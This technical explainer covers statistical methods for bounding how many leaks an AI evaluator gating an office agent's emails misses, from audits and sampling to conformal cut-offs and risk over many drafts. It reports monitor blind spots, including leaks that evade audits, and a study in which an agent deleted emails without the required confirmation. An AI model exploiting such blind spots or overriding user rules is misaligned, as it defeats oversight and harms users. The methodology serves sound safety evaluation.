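Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no statistical method can correct for missed leaks using the flagged drafts alone. Their proof concerns searches that select documents for human review, where a missed document is lost to every later stage. Applied to the office's emails, it compares two situations with the same drafts and the same flags. Every passed email is safe in the first and a leak in the second. Reviewers who read only flagged drafts see the same thing in both, so any method gives the same upper bound on missed leaks in both. To be right 95% of the time in the second situation, that bound must be high enough, at least 95% of the time, to allow for every passed email being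 a leak.

Adding violations that somebody noticed helps only partly. Anthropic's 52 real actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and may stop paying attention to them. If the evaluator misses the same actions that people miss, its true miss rate is higher than the measured 17%.

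OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that it cannot confidently quantify false-negative rates on open-ended traffic. Nobody has a list of all the violations in such traffic, so the denominator of β is unknown.

### Audits of the emails that passed

The way out is to read some of the passed emails. Suppose the evaluator has passed 1,000,000 emails and caught 500 leaks, which reviewers confirmed by reading every flagged draft. They now pick 3,000 of the passed emails at random and find no leak. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the passed emails are leaks. That is up to about 1,000 leaks. If M is the number missed and C the number caught, then

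β = M / (M + C)

so β could be as high as 1,000/1,500, or 67%.

The same 3,000 labels are fairly good evidence that at least 99.9% of the sent emails are safe, but they provide almost no evidence that the evaluator catches most leaks. Leaks are so rare that they would make up a tiny share of the sent emails even with a poor evaluator. An evaluator that caught only half of all leaks would have let 500 through, and the audit would still have had a 22% chance of finding none of them.

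To show that β is at most 2%, the reviewers would have to rule out more than 10 leaks among the million passed emails. They could do this with a random sample of about 238,000 emails, provided they found no leaks in it. But an evaluator that missed exactly 2% would leave about 10 leaks among the passed emails, and the reviewers would find at least one of them in 93% of samples that size. An evaluator would therefore need a true miss rate well below 2% to be likely to pass this audit.

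Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that choosing each email based on what reviewers have already found can reduce the reading only to a limited extent. Their theorem covers any audit that gives a valid bound wherever the misses are, including adaptive audits and audits that also label every flagged item. To rule out 11 or more leaks with 95% confidence, and to succeed in doing so at least 95% of the time when there are none, reviewers must read about 82,000 of the million emails on average.

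Audits of this kind work much better when the thing sought is common. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a search flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 300 of the other 70,000 and find none relevant, so the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences, with 97.5% confidence. They also read 500 of the flagged sentences and find 100 relevant, so the search caught at least 4,983, also with 97.5% confidence. Adding the two chances of error gives 95% confidence, from 800 labels, that the search missed at most 853/(853 + 4,983), or 15%, of the relevant sentences. If one of the 300 had been relevant, the upper bound on missed sentences would have been 1,287 instead of 853.

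### Sampling where misses are likely

Nearly all the emails in a random sample are obviously harmless. Reviewers could instead sample more heavily from emails that the evaluator only just passed, as long as they correct for the oversampling. Let θ be the share of passed emails that are leaks.

In stratified sampling, the reviewers divide the passed emails into groups, called strata. If stratum s contains a share wₛ of the passed emails, and the reviewers find kₛ leaks among the nₛ emails they read from it, the estimate is

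θ̂ = Σ wₛ kₛ / nₛ

Suppose the million passed emails contain 1,000 leaks, and 900 of these are among the 10,000 emails that scored close to the evaluator's cut-off. If reviewers read 3,000 emails picked at random from the whole million, their estimate of the number of leaks has a standard error of about 580. If they instead read 1,500 from the borderline group and 1,500 from the rest, the standard error falls to about 270.

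A guaranteed bound is a different matter. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give one for stratified audits, which adds up the Clopper–Pearson bounds of the strata:

θ ≤ Σ wₛ U(kₛ, nₛ, ηₛ), where the ηₛ add up to η

If the reviewers find no leak in either group of 1,500, this bound allows about 2,460 leaks, whereas a random sample of 3,000 emails with no leaks would have given a bound of about 1,000. The bound is looser because the large group now gets only half the labels, and we can't assume that it is safer than the borderline group. Stratifying by suspicion helps estimate the number of leaks but can raise the upper bound on that number.

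Importance sampling takes the idea down to individual emails. The reviewers draw email i with probability qᵢ, which is higher for suspicious emails, and give each leak they find a weight that cancels the extra attention. With N passed emails and n draws,

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ / (N qᵢ)

where zᵢ is 1 if the email drawn is a leak and 0 if not. A leak that was 50 times as likely to come up as under random sampling counts for one fiftieth. The estimate is right on average if every leak has some chance of selection. The ideal qᵢ would select only leaks, but anyone who knew how to do that wouldn't need the audit, so reviewers use a score as a stand-in.

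Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods by using importance sampling within each stratum. They simulated audits on six datasets and compared each method's mean squared error with that of random sampling. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where the classifier's error rate was about 1%, the combined method with 100 labels reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 9, roughly what nine times as many random labels would have achieved. On a company's own dataset, where the classifier's error rate was 0.44%, the factor was 6.3 with 500 labels.

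The gains depended heavily on how well the scores predicted errors. On breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, with a factor of 0.92, and the combined method reached only 1.65. Dividing MNIST into strata by predicted digit gave no benefit without importance sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also estimated the rate of all errors, not of misses alone, and even their lowest rate is about 200 times the share of leaks among the office's passed emails. Their results are encouraging for audits of evaluators, but they don't show that a gain of 6 or 9 would hold for misses that rare.

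The greatest danger is a violation that the evaluator confidently passes. Suppose it passes 100 emails that discuss an acquisition by its code name, and rates them so harmless that each is one fiftieth as likely to be selected for audit as it would be in a random sample. An audit of 3,000 emails would include none of them 99.4% of the time, and the reviewers would report that this kind of leak doesn't occur. In nearly all other cases, the reviewers would find one, give it a weight of 50, and report almost 17,000 leaks. The estimates would average the correct 100 over many audits, but the office does only one audit.

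*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows a similar problem in practice, comparing several methods of estimating rare failures against direct counts. Where the samples covered the failures worst, importance sampling gave estimates far below the count, or far above it when one rare failure turned up and dominated the result. The effective sample size, which *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) includes among its checks, is a partial safeguard. It is usually defined as (Σw)²/Σw², where the w are the weights of the sampled items, and it falls well below n if the weights are very unequal. Because it uses only sampled items, it can't reveal a heavily weighted email that the audit never drew.

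### Planted violations

Testers can avoid the search by adding their own unsafe drafts to the traffic and setting the mail server to discard any that get through. They know how many they planted, so they can apply the Clopper–Pearson bound directly, and they can plant as many as they like. If the human reviewers don't know which drafts are planted, the testers can also check whether reviewers approve leaks that the evaluator correctly flagged.

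The bound covers only the kind of draft that the testers thought of. In the earlier example, the evaluator's overall β was 2%, but it missed only 0.5% of leaks that quoted a document. A team that planted 1,000 quotations would expect 5 misses, and would then report with 95% confidence that β is at most about 1.05%. That bound would be correct for quotations but too low for the office's leaks as a whole.

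Anthropic's results suggest that synthetic tests can understate an evaluator's false-negative rate. Its evaluator missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go, many of them disguised. This was a third of its miss rate on 52 real actions. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because the 95% lower bound for the real actions is about 9% and the 95% upper bound for the synthetic ones is about 7%. But the two sets also contain different kinds of misbehaviour. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the evaluator had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A synthetic attempt to send data to an unknown server may seldom raise the question of consent, so some of the gap may come from the type of action rather than from its being synthetic.

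One compromise is to start from real leaks and have a program reword them. For such tests, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a bound on the chance that at least one rewording of a violation gets through. This suits the office agent, which may rephrase a draft after the evaluator blocks it. If 300 real leaks each have ten rewordings and the evaluator catches all 3,000, the bound is still based on n = 300, because rewordings of the same leak tend to succeed or fail together. The bound also covers only the kinds of rewording that the program produces.

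### Errors in the labels

So far, we have assumed that the reviewers' verdicts are correct. The effect of wrong verdicts depends on the kind of test. Suppose a test set contains 300 drafts that reviewers labelled unsafe, but 6 of them are harmless. An evaluator that makes no errors will pass those 6, and the testers will record a miss rate of 2%.

In an audit of passed emails, false alarms by the reviewers matter even more. Let f be the share of safe emails that a reviewer wrongly calls leaks, and let r be the share of real leaks that the reviewer recognises. The share of emails that the reviewer labels as leaks is then

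rθ + f(1 − θ)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* works through the case where 0.1% of items are violations and a language model labels them. If f is also 0.1%, about half of the violations the model reports are false. In the office's outbox, only about 2 in 100,000 emails are leaks. A reviewer with f = 0.1% and r = 90% would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 50, and about 98% of the reported "misses" would be the reviewer's own mistakes. Having a second reader check every email that the first calls a leak would remove most of these mistakes, and few emails would need the second check.

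Leaks that the reviewers overlook are harder to deal with, since nobody looks at those emails again. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that dividing the bound from a passed-pool audit by the lowest rate at which reviewers recognise leaks still gives a valid bound. If reviewers recognise at least 90% of leaks, the upper bound from the audit of 3,000 emails rises from 1,000 missed leaks to about 1,110, and the bound on β rises from 67% to 69%.

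The correction is small only if the 90% recognition rate holds for every kind of leak, including the kinds that the evaluator misses. A reviewer who has never heard of Project Heron will see nothing wrong with an email about it, for much the same reason that the evaluator missed it. Reviewers might recognize almost none of these leaks, and the audit would then give no useful bound on how many there are. The 500 caught leaks also need checking, because if reviewers wrongly confirmed some harmless flagged drafts as leaks, C is too large and the estimate of β is too low.

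### Two checkers and capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. The same method can estimate the number of leaks without anyone reading a large sample of harmless emails. It needs a second checker that looks for leaks in the same traffic, such as a compliance team that investigates by its own methods.

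Suppose the evaluator catches 500 leaks and the compliance team finds 200, of which the evaluator caught 160, or 80%. If the evaluator caught the same share of all leaks, there were 500/0.8 = 625 in total, so it missed 125 and β is about 20%. In general, if the first checker finds *a* leaks, the second finds *b*, and *m* leaks appear in both sets, the estimated total is *ab*/*m* and the first checker's estimated miss rate is 1 − *m*/*b*.

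The estimate assumes independence, meaning that a leak found by one checker is no more likely than any other leak to be found by the second. This is doubtful when some leaks are easier to spot than others. Suppose there are 1,000 leaks. Half quote documents, and each checker catches 90% of these. The other half use code names, and each checker catches 10%. Even if the checkers work independently within each half, each will find 500 leaks, with 410 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 610 leaks and a β of 18%, although the true β is 50%.

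If the office knew about the two kinds of leak, it could do the calculation separately for each and get the right answer. But it can't tell from the counts that it needs to. Two checkers produce three numbers (leaks found only by the first, only by the second, and by both), and the method uses them to estimate three unknowns, so the fit is perfect whether or not the assumption holds. Where both checkers probably find the same easy leaks, the office should expect the true β to be higher than the estimate.

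## How to set a threshold or certify a system with a checker that errs

An evaluator usually gives each draft a suspicion score, and the gate blocks every draft that scores at or above a cut-off. If the evaluator misses too many leaks in testing, the office can lower the cut-off until it misses few enough, but this also causes more false alarms. It is hard to know how far to lower the cut-off when the office has only a limited number of known leaks to test on.

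### A cut-off for a target miss rate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple rule for this. For the office, it has three steps:

1. Collect n unsafe drafts that played no part in building the evaluator, and have the evaluator score them. These are the calibration drafts.
2. For each possible cut-off c, count the calibration drafts that score below c and would therefore pass. Call this number k(c).
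3. Pick the highest cut-off that satisfies

(k(c) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ b

where b is the target miss rate. (Angelopoulos and colleagues write α for the target, which has nothing to do with false alarms.)

If the office has 199 calibration drafts and a target of 2%, k(c) + 1 can be at most 4, so the evaluator may miss at most three of the drafts. The office therefore sets the cut-off at the fourth-lowest score.

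The added 1 stands for the next unsafe draft. Someone who could see its score along with the other 199 could choose the highest cut-off that misses at most four of the 200. If the drafts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 200 is equally likely, the new draft is no more likely than any other to be among the ones missed. The evaluator would therefore miss it with probability at most 4/200, or 2%. The office can't see the new score, so it counts the new draft as a miss and allows only three others. Its cut-off is never higher than the one chosen with all 200 scores, and a lower cut-off never misses a draft that a higher one would catch, so the office's chance of missing the new draft is also at most 2%.

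Leaving out the 1 would allow four misses in 200 calibration drafts, which is exactly 2%, but a cut-off that allowed four would miss the next unsafe draft with probability 5/201, or about 2.5%. The 1 also means that the office needs at least 49 calibration drafts for a 2% target. With fewer, even a cut-off with no misses fails the test, and the office would have to block everything.

The rule also works for partial failures. If the evaluator marks confidential sentences, for example, the loss on a draft could be the share of them it misses, and the sum of these losses replaces k(c). The rule then often leaves part of the allowance unused, because it assumes that the new draft has the largest possible loss. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) describes a refinement that recovers some of this allowance. It is never more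 conservative than the original rule and also requires only exchangeable data. In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of labelled images, with a target average loss of 15%, the original rule reached 14.21% and the refinement reached 14.95%. The refinement's predictions were also more specific, averaging 8.92 candidate labels per image instead of 10.77. The refinement would not help the office in the example with 199 drafts, because the chance of missing the next unsafe draft is already exactly 2% if no two scores are equal.

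### An average over calibration samples

The 2% is an average over the random draw of both the new case and the calibration data, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. Once the office has drawn its 199 drafts and set its cut-off, the evaluator has a fixed miss rate β, which may be above or below 2%.

If many offices each calibrated the same evaluator on their own 199 independent drafts, their miss rates would average 2%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. About 44% of the offices would have a miss rate above 2%, and one in twenty would have a miss rate above 3.85%. No office could tell from its own calibration data whether its miss rate was one of the high ones.

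Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show the same pattern. In one, a model marks the pixels of a medical image that belong to a gut polyp, and the loss is the share of polyp pixels it misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Some of that spread comes from having only 781 test images per split, but many splits must have ended above 10%.

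### Learn-then-test

An office that wants 95% confidence in its own cut-off needs a stricter method. Learn-then-test treats each candidate cut-off as a hypothesis to test. In one version, fixed-sequence testing, the office lists the candidates before it looks at the calibration results, starting with the most cautious. It then computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miss rate for each candidate in turn. A candidate passes if its bound is at most b. The office stops at the first failure and may use any candidate that has passed.

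To meet a 2% target with 95% confidence, the evaluator must not miss any of the 199 drafts. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.5%, but one miss raises it to about 2.4%. The minimum sample is 149 drafts instead of 49. The stricter cut-off, at the lowest of the 199 scores, also leads to more false alarms. Its true miss rate is about 0.5% on average, a quarter of the target.

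Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need the usual correction for testing many candidates, even though each test is another chance of a false pass. The office can end up with an unsafe cut-off only if the first candidate on the list with a true miss rate above the target passes its test, and the chance of that is at most η.

This argument does not require later candidates to miss more than earlier ones, but conformal risk control does. The difference matters if the office is choosing among prompts for the evaluator instead of cut-offs. Suppose it tries 100 prompts, each with a true miss rate of 4% and errors independent of the others. Each prompt has about a 4% chance of missing three or fewer of the 199 drafts, so the chance that at least one does is about 98%. The office would pick that prompt and believe it had met its 2% target.

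Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, calculate how far the expected loss can exceed the target in such cases. The excess is at most on the order of √(log m / n) for m candidates and n calibration cases, so it grows slowly with m. With 100 candidates, the bound is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 0.8 points for 50,000. They suggest aiming below the target by this amount. That works well for a target of 20%, but an office with a 2% target would need tens of thousands of known leaks for calibration.

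### The price in false alarms

A guarantee on misses does not limit how many harmless items the evaluator flags. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to calculate that number for medical summaries written by a language model. Its system flags summary sentences that the source doesn't support, using conformal risk control to choose the cut-off. The target is that at most 15% of documents contain an unsupported sentence that the system fails to flag. On all five datasets, the average rate over 100 random splits met the target, ranging from 5.7% to 12.8%.

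The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two follow from them approximately.

| Source of the summaries | Sentences unsupported | Sentences flagged | Unsupported sentences caught | False-alarm rate α | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 4.4% | 13.7% | 87.5% | 10% | 28% |
| Hospital stays | 6.1% | 13.5% | 85.7% | 9% | 39% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 6.6% | 24.4% | 82.9% | 20% | 22% |
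| Discharge notes | 8.5% | 22.6% | 94.9% | 16% | 36% |
| Research articles | 4.4% | 7.7% | 86.2% | 4% | 49% |

Most flags are therefore false alarms on every dataset. A clinician can check a few flagged sentences in a summary, but with a 10% false-alarm rate, the office agent's gate would hold back about 50 harmless emails a day.

The system also looks for important source sentences that the summary leaves out. It flags a sentence if its importance score and its omission score both reach their cut-offs, so Bedi and colleagues have to choose a pair. They use learn-then-test on 441 pairs and take the passing pair that produces the fewest flags. The expected share of unflagged omissions is then at most 15% with 95% confidence. The average share in the tests was between 2.0% and 10.4%, but the false-alarm rate works out at 20% to 57%. They also show that calibrating one cut-off and adding the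 other afterwards can break the guarantee. The office would make the same mistake if it calibrated its evaluator and then decided to block only drafts addressed to outsiders, because some leaks that the evaluator catches would then go out.

The 15% target for unsupported sentences resembles the residual violation rate πβ more than the miss rate β, because it is a share of all documents, including those with nothing to flag. An office could calibrate on all its drafts in the same way, but to keep the chance of a leak at 2 in 100,000 it would need at least 49,999 labelled drafts and no misses. GPT-5 labelled the data in the medical study, so the guarantee is about errors that GPT-5 would recognise. On 46 documents that clinicians labelled, the system flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences they identified, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

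### Judges that abstain

An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this to language models that judge whether answers to factual questions are correct. The system accepts a verdict if the judge's uncertainty is below a cut-off. Otherwise the judge searches the web and tries again, with a second cut-off. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and leaves the case to a human. The designers choose the two cut-offs to accept as many verdicts as possible while keeping the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts below a limit.

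Badshah and colleagues prove the guarantee for a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance. Searching for the best pair on the calibration data weakens it, for the same reason that picking the best of 100 prompts does. They therefore also report a cautious variant that divides η by the number of pairs. This can make the bound much looser. If each cut-off has 1,000 possible values, there are a million pairs, and from 1,000 accepted verdicts without an error we could conclude only that the error rate is at most 1.7%, instead of 0.3%.

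The more serious problem for the office is that the bound counts misses and false alarms together. An evaluator that confidently passed every draft would be wrong about only 0.1% of them, while the office's actual evaluator is wrong about 1%, nearly all false alarms. A limit on wrong verdicts would therefore favour the evaluator that catches nothing. For abstention to be useful here, the office would have to limit the share of unsafe drafts that the evaluator misses and hold back every draft on which it abstains.

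### Certifying an agent with an imperfect judge

A checker that errs can also help show that an agent rarely fails. Suppose the office is considering a cheaper agent and wants evidence that fewer than 5% of its drafts contain a factual error. Staff can check a few hundred drafts by hand, and a language model acting as judge can check 10,000. Here a violation is a factual error, π is the share of drafts that have one, and α and β are the judge's error rates.

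Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive the flag rate at which π would be exactly at the limit. As with reviewers who mislabel emails in an audit, correct flags and false alarms add up, so the judge's flag rate φ is

φ = π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α

The flag rate rises with π, the share of drafts that are bad, as long as the judge flags bad drafts more often than good ones. If the judge flags 90% of bad drafts and 5% of good ones, an agent at the 5% error limit has a flag rate of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%. An agent with no errors would still have a flag rate of 5%.

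A measured rate just below 9.25% could be down to luck, so the test subtracts a safety margin. Let π₀ be the limit on π, φ₀ the flag rate at that limit, N the number of drafts that only the judge has checked, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of bad and good drafts that staff have labelled. The office certifies the agent if the measured flag rate is below

φ₀ − z √( φ₀(1 − φ₀)/N + π₀²β(1 − β)/n₁ + (1 − π₀)²α(1 − α)/n₀ )

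where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of certifying an agent that is exactly at the limit. (Feng and colleagues write α for π₀ and ζ for that chance.) Each term under the root is the variance from one source of error. With N = 10,000, n₁ = 100 and n₀ = 400, they are as follows.

| Source of error | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which 10,000 drafts the judge checked | 0.0000084 | 0.29 points | 7% |
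| The estimate of β from 100 bad drafts | 0.0000023 | 0.15 points | 2% |
| The estimate of α from 400 good drafts | 0.0001072 | 1.04 points | 91% |
| Total | 0.0001178 | 1.09 points | 100% |

The margin is 1.645 × 1.09, or about 1.8 points, so the flag rate has to be below about 7.5%. An agent whose true error rate is 2.9% has a flag rate of about 7.5%, so it would pass only half the time.

Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate α affects the threshold most, because 95% of the drafts are good when the agent's error rate is at the limit. A one-point error in α shifts the expected flag rate by 0.95 points, compared with 0.05 points for a one-point error in β. Having the judge check a million drafts instead of 10,000 would hardly change the threshold. Labelling 1,600 good drafts instead of 400 would raise the threshold to about 8.2%, and an agent with an error rate of 3.8% would then have an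 even chance of passing.

### When human labels alone do better

The office could also ignore the judge and have staff check 500 drafts picked at random. It could certify the agent if they found at most 16 errors, and an agent with an error rate of 3.3% would have about an even chance of passing. This is slightly better than the 2.9% with the judge, for the same number of labels. (The 100 bad and 400 good drafts can't themselves be a random sample from an agent near the limit, since a fifth of them are bad. The office must have collected extra bad drafts, and the test assumes that the judge catches those as often as it catches the new agent's own errors.)

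Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps, assuming that the labelled outputs are a random sample and the judge checks a very large number of others. The judge's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1.6% if the limit is 5%, the agent's error rate is 3% and the judge catches 90% of errors. The judge in the example has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it doesn't meet the condition. The same judge would easily meet it if the limit were 25% and the agent's error rate 15%, because false alarms would then be a much smaller share of the flags.

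Using the judge compares even less favorably when violations are rare. Suppose the office wants to show that at most 0.2% of drafts have confidential text, the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge is as good as the text evaluator (β = 0.02, α = 0.01). For an even chance of showing this, staff working alone would have to label about 5,400 random drafts. With the judge's help, they would have to label about 28,000 harmless drafts just to measure its false-alarm rate accurately enough.

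*Noisy but Valid* simulated the test with a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, using a judge that caught 95% of failures. When the judge's false-alarm rate was 5%, the test did clearly better than human labels alone. When the rate was 50%, it did no better, or worse. Feng and colleagues also ran the test on two small language models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and on a larger one whose answers other people had already labelled as safe or unsafe, repeating each test 1,000 times with new samples. They report that wrongful certifications stayed at or below about 5% throughout, and that capable judges made it easier to certify models that met the limit.

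Feng and colleagues also compared the test with an "oracle" version that knows the judge's error rates exactly. No practical method matched it. In the worked example, the oracle's threshold would be about 8.8% instead of 7.5%, and an agent would have an even chance of passing with an error rate of 4.4% instead of 2.9%. The gap comes entirely from having to estimate α and β. Assuming a range for the judge's error rates based on earlier experience can narrow it, but they warn that the test may certify too many bad models if the true rates lie outside that range.

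### Whether the error control is exact

The theorem in *Noisy but Valid* bounds the probability of wrongful certification by η plus terms that shrink as the square roots of the three sample sizes grow, but it doesn't give the size of those terms. This is weaker than the finite-sample control stated in the abstract. The proof also treats the measured rates as normally distributed, which the paper lists as a limitation, especially for very small calibration sets and rare failures. The 5% is therefore an approximation, unlike the confidence level of a Clopper–Pearson bound.

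In the worked example, the approximation errs on the safe side. By direct calculation, the chance of certifying an agent exactly at the limit is about 3%. Small calibration sets are riskier because the sample can make the judge look worse than it is. If staff happen to label several good drafts that the judge wrongly flags, the estimate of α is too high, and the office attributes too many flags to the judge's errors and too few to the agent's violations.

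Feng and colleagues describe a case where this probably happened. They used 25 labelled tweets to test whether a classifier's error rate was below a limit of 30%, when it was actually 41%. The judge flagged 9 of the 17 labelled tweets that the classifier got right, so the estimate of α was 53% and the expected flag rate at the limit was 67%. The actual flag rate was lower, at about 45%, so the test certified the classifier.

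An office that wants an exact guarantee can use Clopper–Pearson bounds for all three rates, which Feng and colleagues suggest for future versions. The simplest way is to give each bound a third of the 5% error. The office then takes the lowest plausible values of α and 1 − β, and checks that the highest plausible flag rate is below the flag rate those values imply at the limit. In the worked example, this lowers the threshold from about 7.5% to about 6.3%, and an agent would need an error rate of about 1.6% for an even chance of passing.

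### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge without estimating its two error rates. It starts from the share of errors that staff found in a random sample and corrects it by comparing the judge's flag rates on the two sets of drafts:

estimate of π = staff's error rate + w × (flag rate on the large set − flag rate on the labelled set)

Suppose staff find errors in 3.0% of 500 random drafts. The judge flags 7.4% of these drafts and 7.6% of the other 10,000, so the labelled sample seems to contain slightly fewer errors than usual. With w = 1, we add the full 0.2-point difference to the staff's figure, which raises the estimate to 3.2%. The judge's systematic mistakes largely cancel because they affect both flag rates equally.

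The original method always uses w = 1, which can make the estimate less precise than the staff's figure alone. This happens with a true error rate of 3% and the judge's error rates from the example, because the correction adds too much noise. A later version, PPI++, chooses the w that minimises the variance. Here that is about 0.34, and the 500 labels then give roughly the precision that 700 would give without the judge. A third version, Ridge PPI, reduces w further to make it more stable when there are few labels.

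In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, these methods usually certified good models more often than the noisy test did, especially with poor judges, but less often than the oracle. Feng and colleagues argue that their own test is still useful because it shows how good the judge is and which of its errors matters most. It can also use bad drafts collected from elsewhere, whereas prediction-powered inference requires the labelled drafts to be a random sample of the agent's work. The tests based on prediction-powered inference also rely on a normal approximation, even though a sample of 500 with an error rate of 3% contains only about 15 errors.

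## How missed violations accumulate over many decisions

A residual violation rate of 2 in 100,000 sounds tiny, but the office agent writes 182,500 drafts a year, so the office should expect 182,500 × 0.00002 = 3.65 leaks a year. If every draft has the same chance πβ of becoming a leak, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in T drafts is

P(any leak within T) = 1 − (1 − πβ)ᵀ

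| Period | Drafts | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 week | 3,500 | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 100 days | 50,000 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 1 year | 182,500 | 3.65 | 97% |

The 1% yearly target needs a β of about 0.000055, or 1/365 of the evaluator's actual miss rate of 2%. Testing the evaluator on fewer than the 55,000 unsafe drafts needed to show this supports only a weaker claim about the year. If the evaluator caught all of 1,000 unsafe drafts, the 95% upper bound on β would be 0.3%, and the chance of a leak within the year could still be as high as 42%. The office could instead make the agent safer, but with β at 2%, the agent could write only one unsafe draft every two years to meet the target.

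### The product formula and the union bound

The formula above multiplies together the chances that each draft does not leak, which is correct only if leaks are independent. The union bound doesn't need this assumption:

P(any leak within T) ≤ P(leak at draft 1) + … + P(leak at draft T)

With a constant rate, the right-hand side is Tπβ, the expected number of leaks. The two formulas agree closely when this total is small. For the 1% yearly target, the union bound requires a β of 0.0000548 and the product formula 0.0000551. For 30 days at the current miss rate, the union bound gives 30% and the product formula 26%. From 100 days onwards, the union bound is 100% or more, so it gives no information.

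Dependence between leaks can make the true chance of a leak higher or lower than the product formula gives. Suppose leaks come in batches of ten because the evaluator misses each new code name for an afternoon. The office still expects 3.65 leaks a year, but in only 0.365 batches, so the chance of any leak is about 31% instead of 97%. Now suppose an insider hides exactly one leak at a random place in every 50,000 drafts. Each draft still has a 2 in 100,000 chance of being the leak, but every 100-day period is certain to contain one, whereas the product formula gives 63%. An office that hasn't established independence should therefore use the union bound.

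The union bound also works with a cut-off set by conformal risk control. If the chance of missing the next unsafe draft is at most 2%, the chance of missing at least one of the next five is at most 10%, even though all five depend on the same calibration sample. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves this for chains of any number of steps. For two steps, it also estimates the risk using the measured correlation between their errors. According to the paper, this estimate is not a guarantee, because the true risk can exceed it if the calibration data overstate the correlation.

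### Decisions that depend on earlier ones

What the agent writes next depends on the replies it has received and the drafts the gate has blocked. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a version of the union bound that allows for this. They apply it to the steps of a reasoning process, but it works equally well for emails. Let eₜ be an upper bound on the chance of a leak at draft t, given everything that has happened up to that point. Then

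P(any leak within T) ≤ E[e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T]

where E is the average over the histories that the agent might go through. The proof averages the chance of a leak at each draft over those histories and then applies the ordinary union bound. *TRACE* (2026) uses the same two steps for unsafe replies in a long conversation.

If the next draft has at most probability e of leaking after any leak-free history, then all T drafts are safe with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. The product formula, 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ, is therefore an upper bound on the probability of any leak, even if the drafts aren't independent. The insider example has no small e, because after 49,999 harmless drafts the last one is certain to leak.

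The bound has to hold for the histories the agent actually reaches, and a test on separate drafts may not show whether it does. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it would not. A user tells an agent to tidy an inbox and to ask before deleting anything. After many unrelated, harmless exchanges, the user asks the agent to resume, and it deletes emails without asking. The paper's benchmark has 103 scenarios of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the history was long and the rule appeared only near its start, compared with 1.0% when the history was short or the user repeated the rule. A test with short histories would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 12.

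### A score in place of the invariant

An inductive invariant holds at the start, and every step preserves it. The probabilistic counterpart replaces the yes-or-no condition with a score B, a non-negative number for each state that measures how close the state is to danger. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, state three requirements:

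1. B is at most γ in every start state.
2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any state, the expected value of B after one step is at most its current value plus c.

If all three hold, then

P(unsafe within T) ≤ γ + cT

An ordinary inductive invariant is a special case. Let B be 0 in the states that satisfy the invariant and 1 in all others. B starts at 0 and stays there, so γ and c are both zero, and so is the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

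The simplest score for the text invariant is 0 before any leak and 1 afterwards. Its expected value rises by πβ per draft, which gives the union bound again. A better score also depends on what the agent is doing. Suppose the agent can leak only while it has a confidential file open. On each draft, it opens a file with probability 0.2% if none is open, and closes an open file with probability 9.7%. While a file is open, 5% of drafts are unsafe and the evaluator misses 2% of these, so each draft leaks with probability 0.1%. In the long run a file is open about 2% of the time, so π and β are the same as before.

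| State | Score now | Expected score after one more draft |
|---|---|---|
| No confidential file open | 0 | 0.00002 |
| Confidential file open | 0.01 | 0.01002 |
| A leak has happened | 1 | 1 |

The score's expected increase is never more than 0.00002, so c = 0.00002. If the day starts with no file open, the chance of a leak in 500 drafts is at most 1%. If it starts with a file open, γ is 0.01 and the bound is 2%. Without the score, the office would have to assume the worst case of e = 0.1% for every draft, and the bound for the day would be 39%.

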